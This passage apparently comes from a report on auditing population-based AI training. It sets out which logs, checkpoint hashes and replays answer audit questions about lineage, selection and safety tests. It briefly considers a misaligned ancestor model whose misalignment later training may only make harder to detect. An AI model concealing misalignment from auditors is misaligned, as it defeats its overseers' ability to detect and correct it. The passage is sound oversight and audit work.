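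If auditors collect the results of discarded models, developers might test fewer of them to avoid a record of failures. An auditor could reduce this incentive by choosing archived checkpoints at random and testing them independently. This works only if the developer saved the checkpoints and committed to their hashes during the run.

Some kinds of record also take far more resources than others. A decision log is small even when it holds every test result, so there is little reason not to require it. Checkpoints take more space, but the auditor needs to test only a sample. Counterfactual replays seem worth running only when someone has found a serious behaviour and the result would change what the developer does next.

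### Questions for an audit

| Question | Record that answers it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the released model descend from? | Copying events and checkpoint hashes | Logs, with checkpoints to confirm them |
| What did selection reward? | Every version of the fitness measure and selection rule | Logs |
| Did a safety test influence selection? | Every use of the test, by the program or by people | Logs |
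| How many models failed the test? | Results for all members, including discarded ones | Logs, with a sample of checkpoints to re-test |
| Were the recorded scores real? | Scored models, evaluation settings and answers | Checkpoints |
| Did a misaligned model affect the released one? | Copies of its weights and uses of its answers or grades | Logs and checkpoints |
| When did a behaviour first appear? | Saved models along the lineage | Checkpoints |
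| Did a particular copy make it more likely? | State of the whole population before the copy | Counterfactual replays |
| How often does the method produce bad models? | Final models from separate runs | Repeat runs |

The question about safety tests has to cover people's decisions as well as automated selection. If an engineer stops a run after a poor safety result and restarts it from an earlier checkpoint, that is also a selection event and belongs in the same log, with the test result that prompted it.

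If the log shows that the released model has a misaligned ancestor, later training may have removed the misalignment or only made it harder to detect. The auditor should therefore test the checkpoints between that ancestor and the released model, preferably with a test that was not used to select them.
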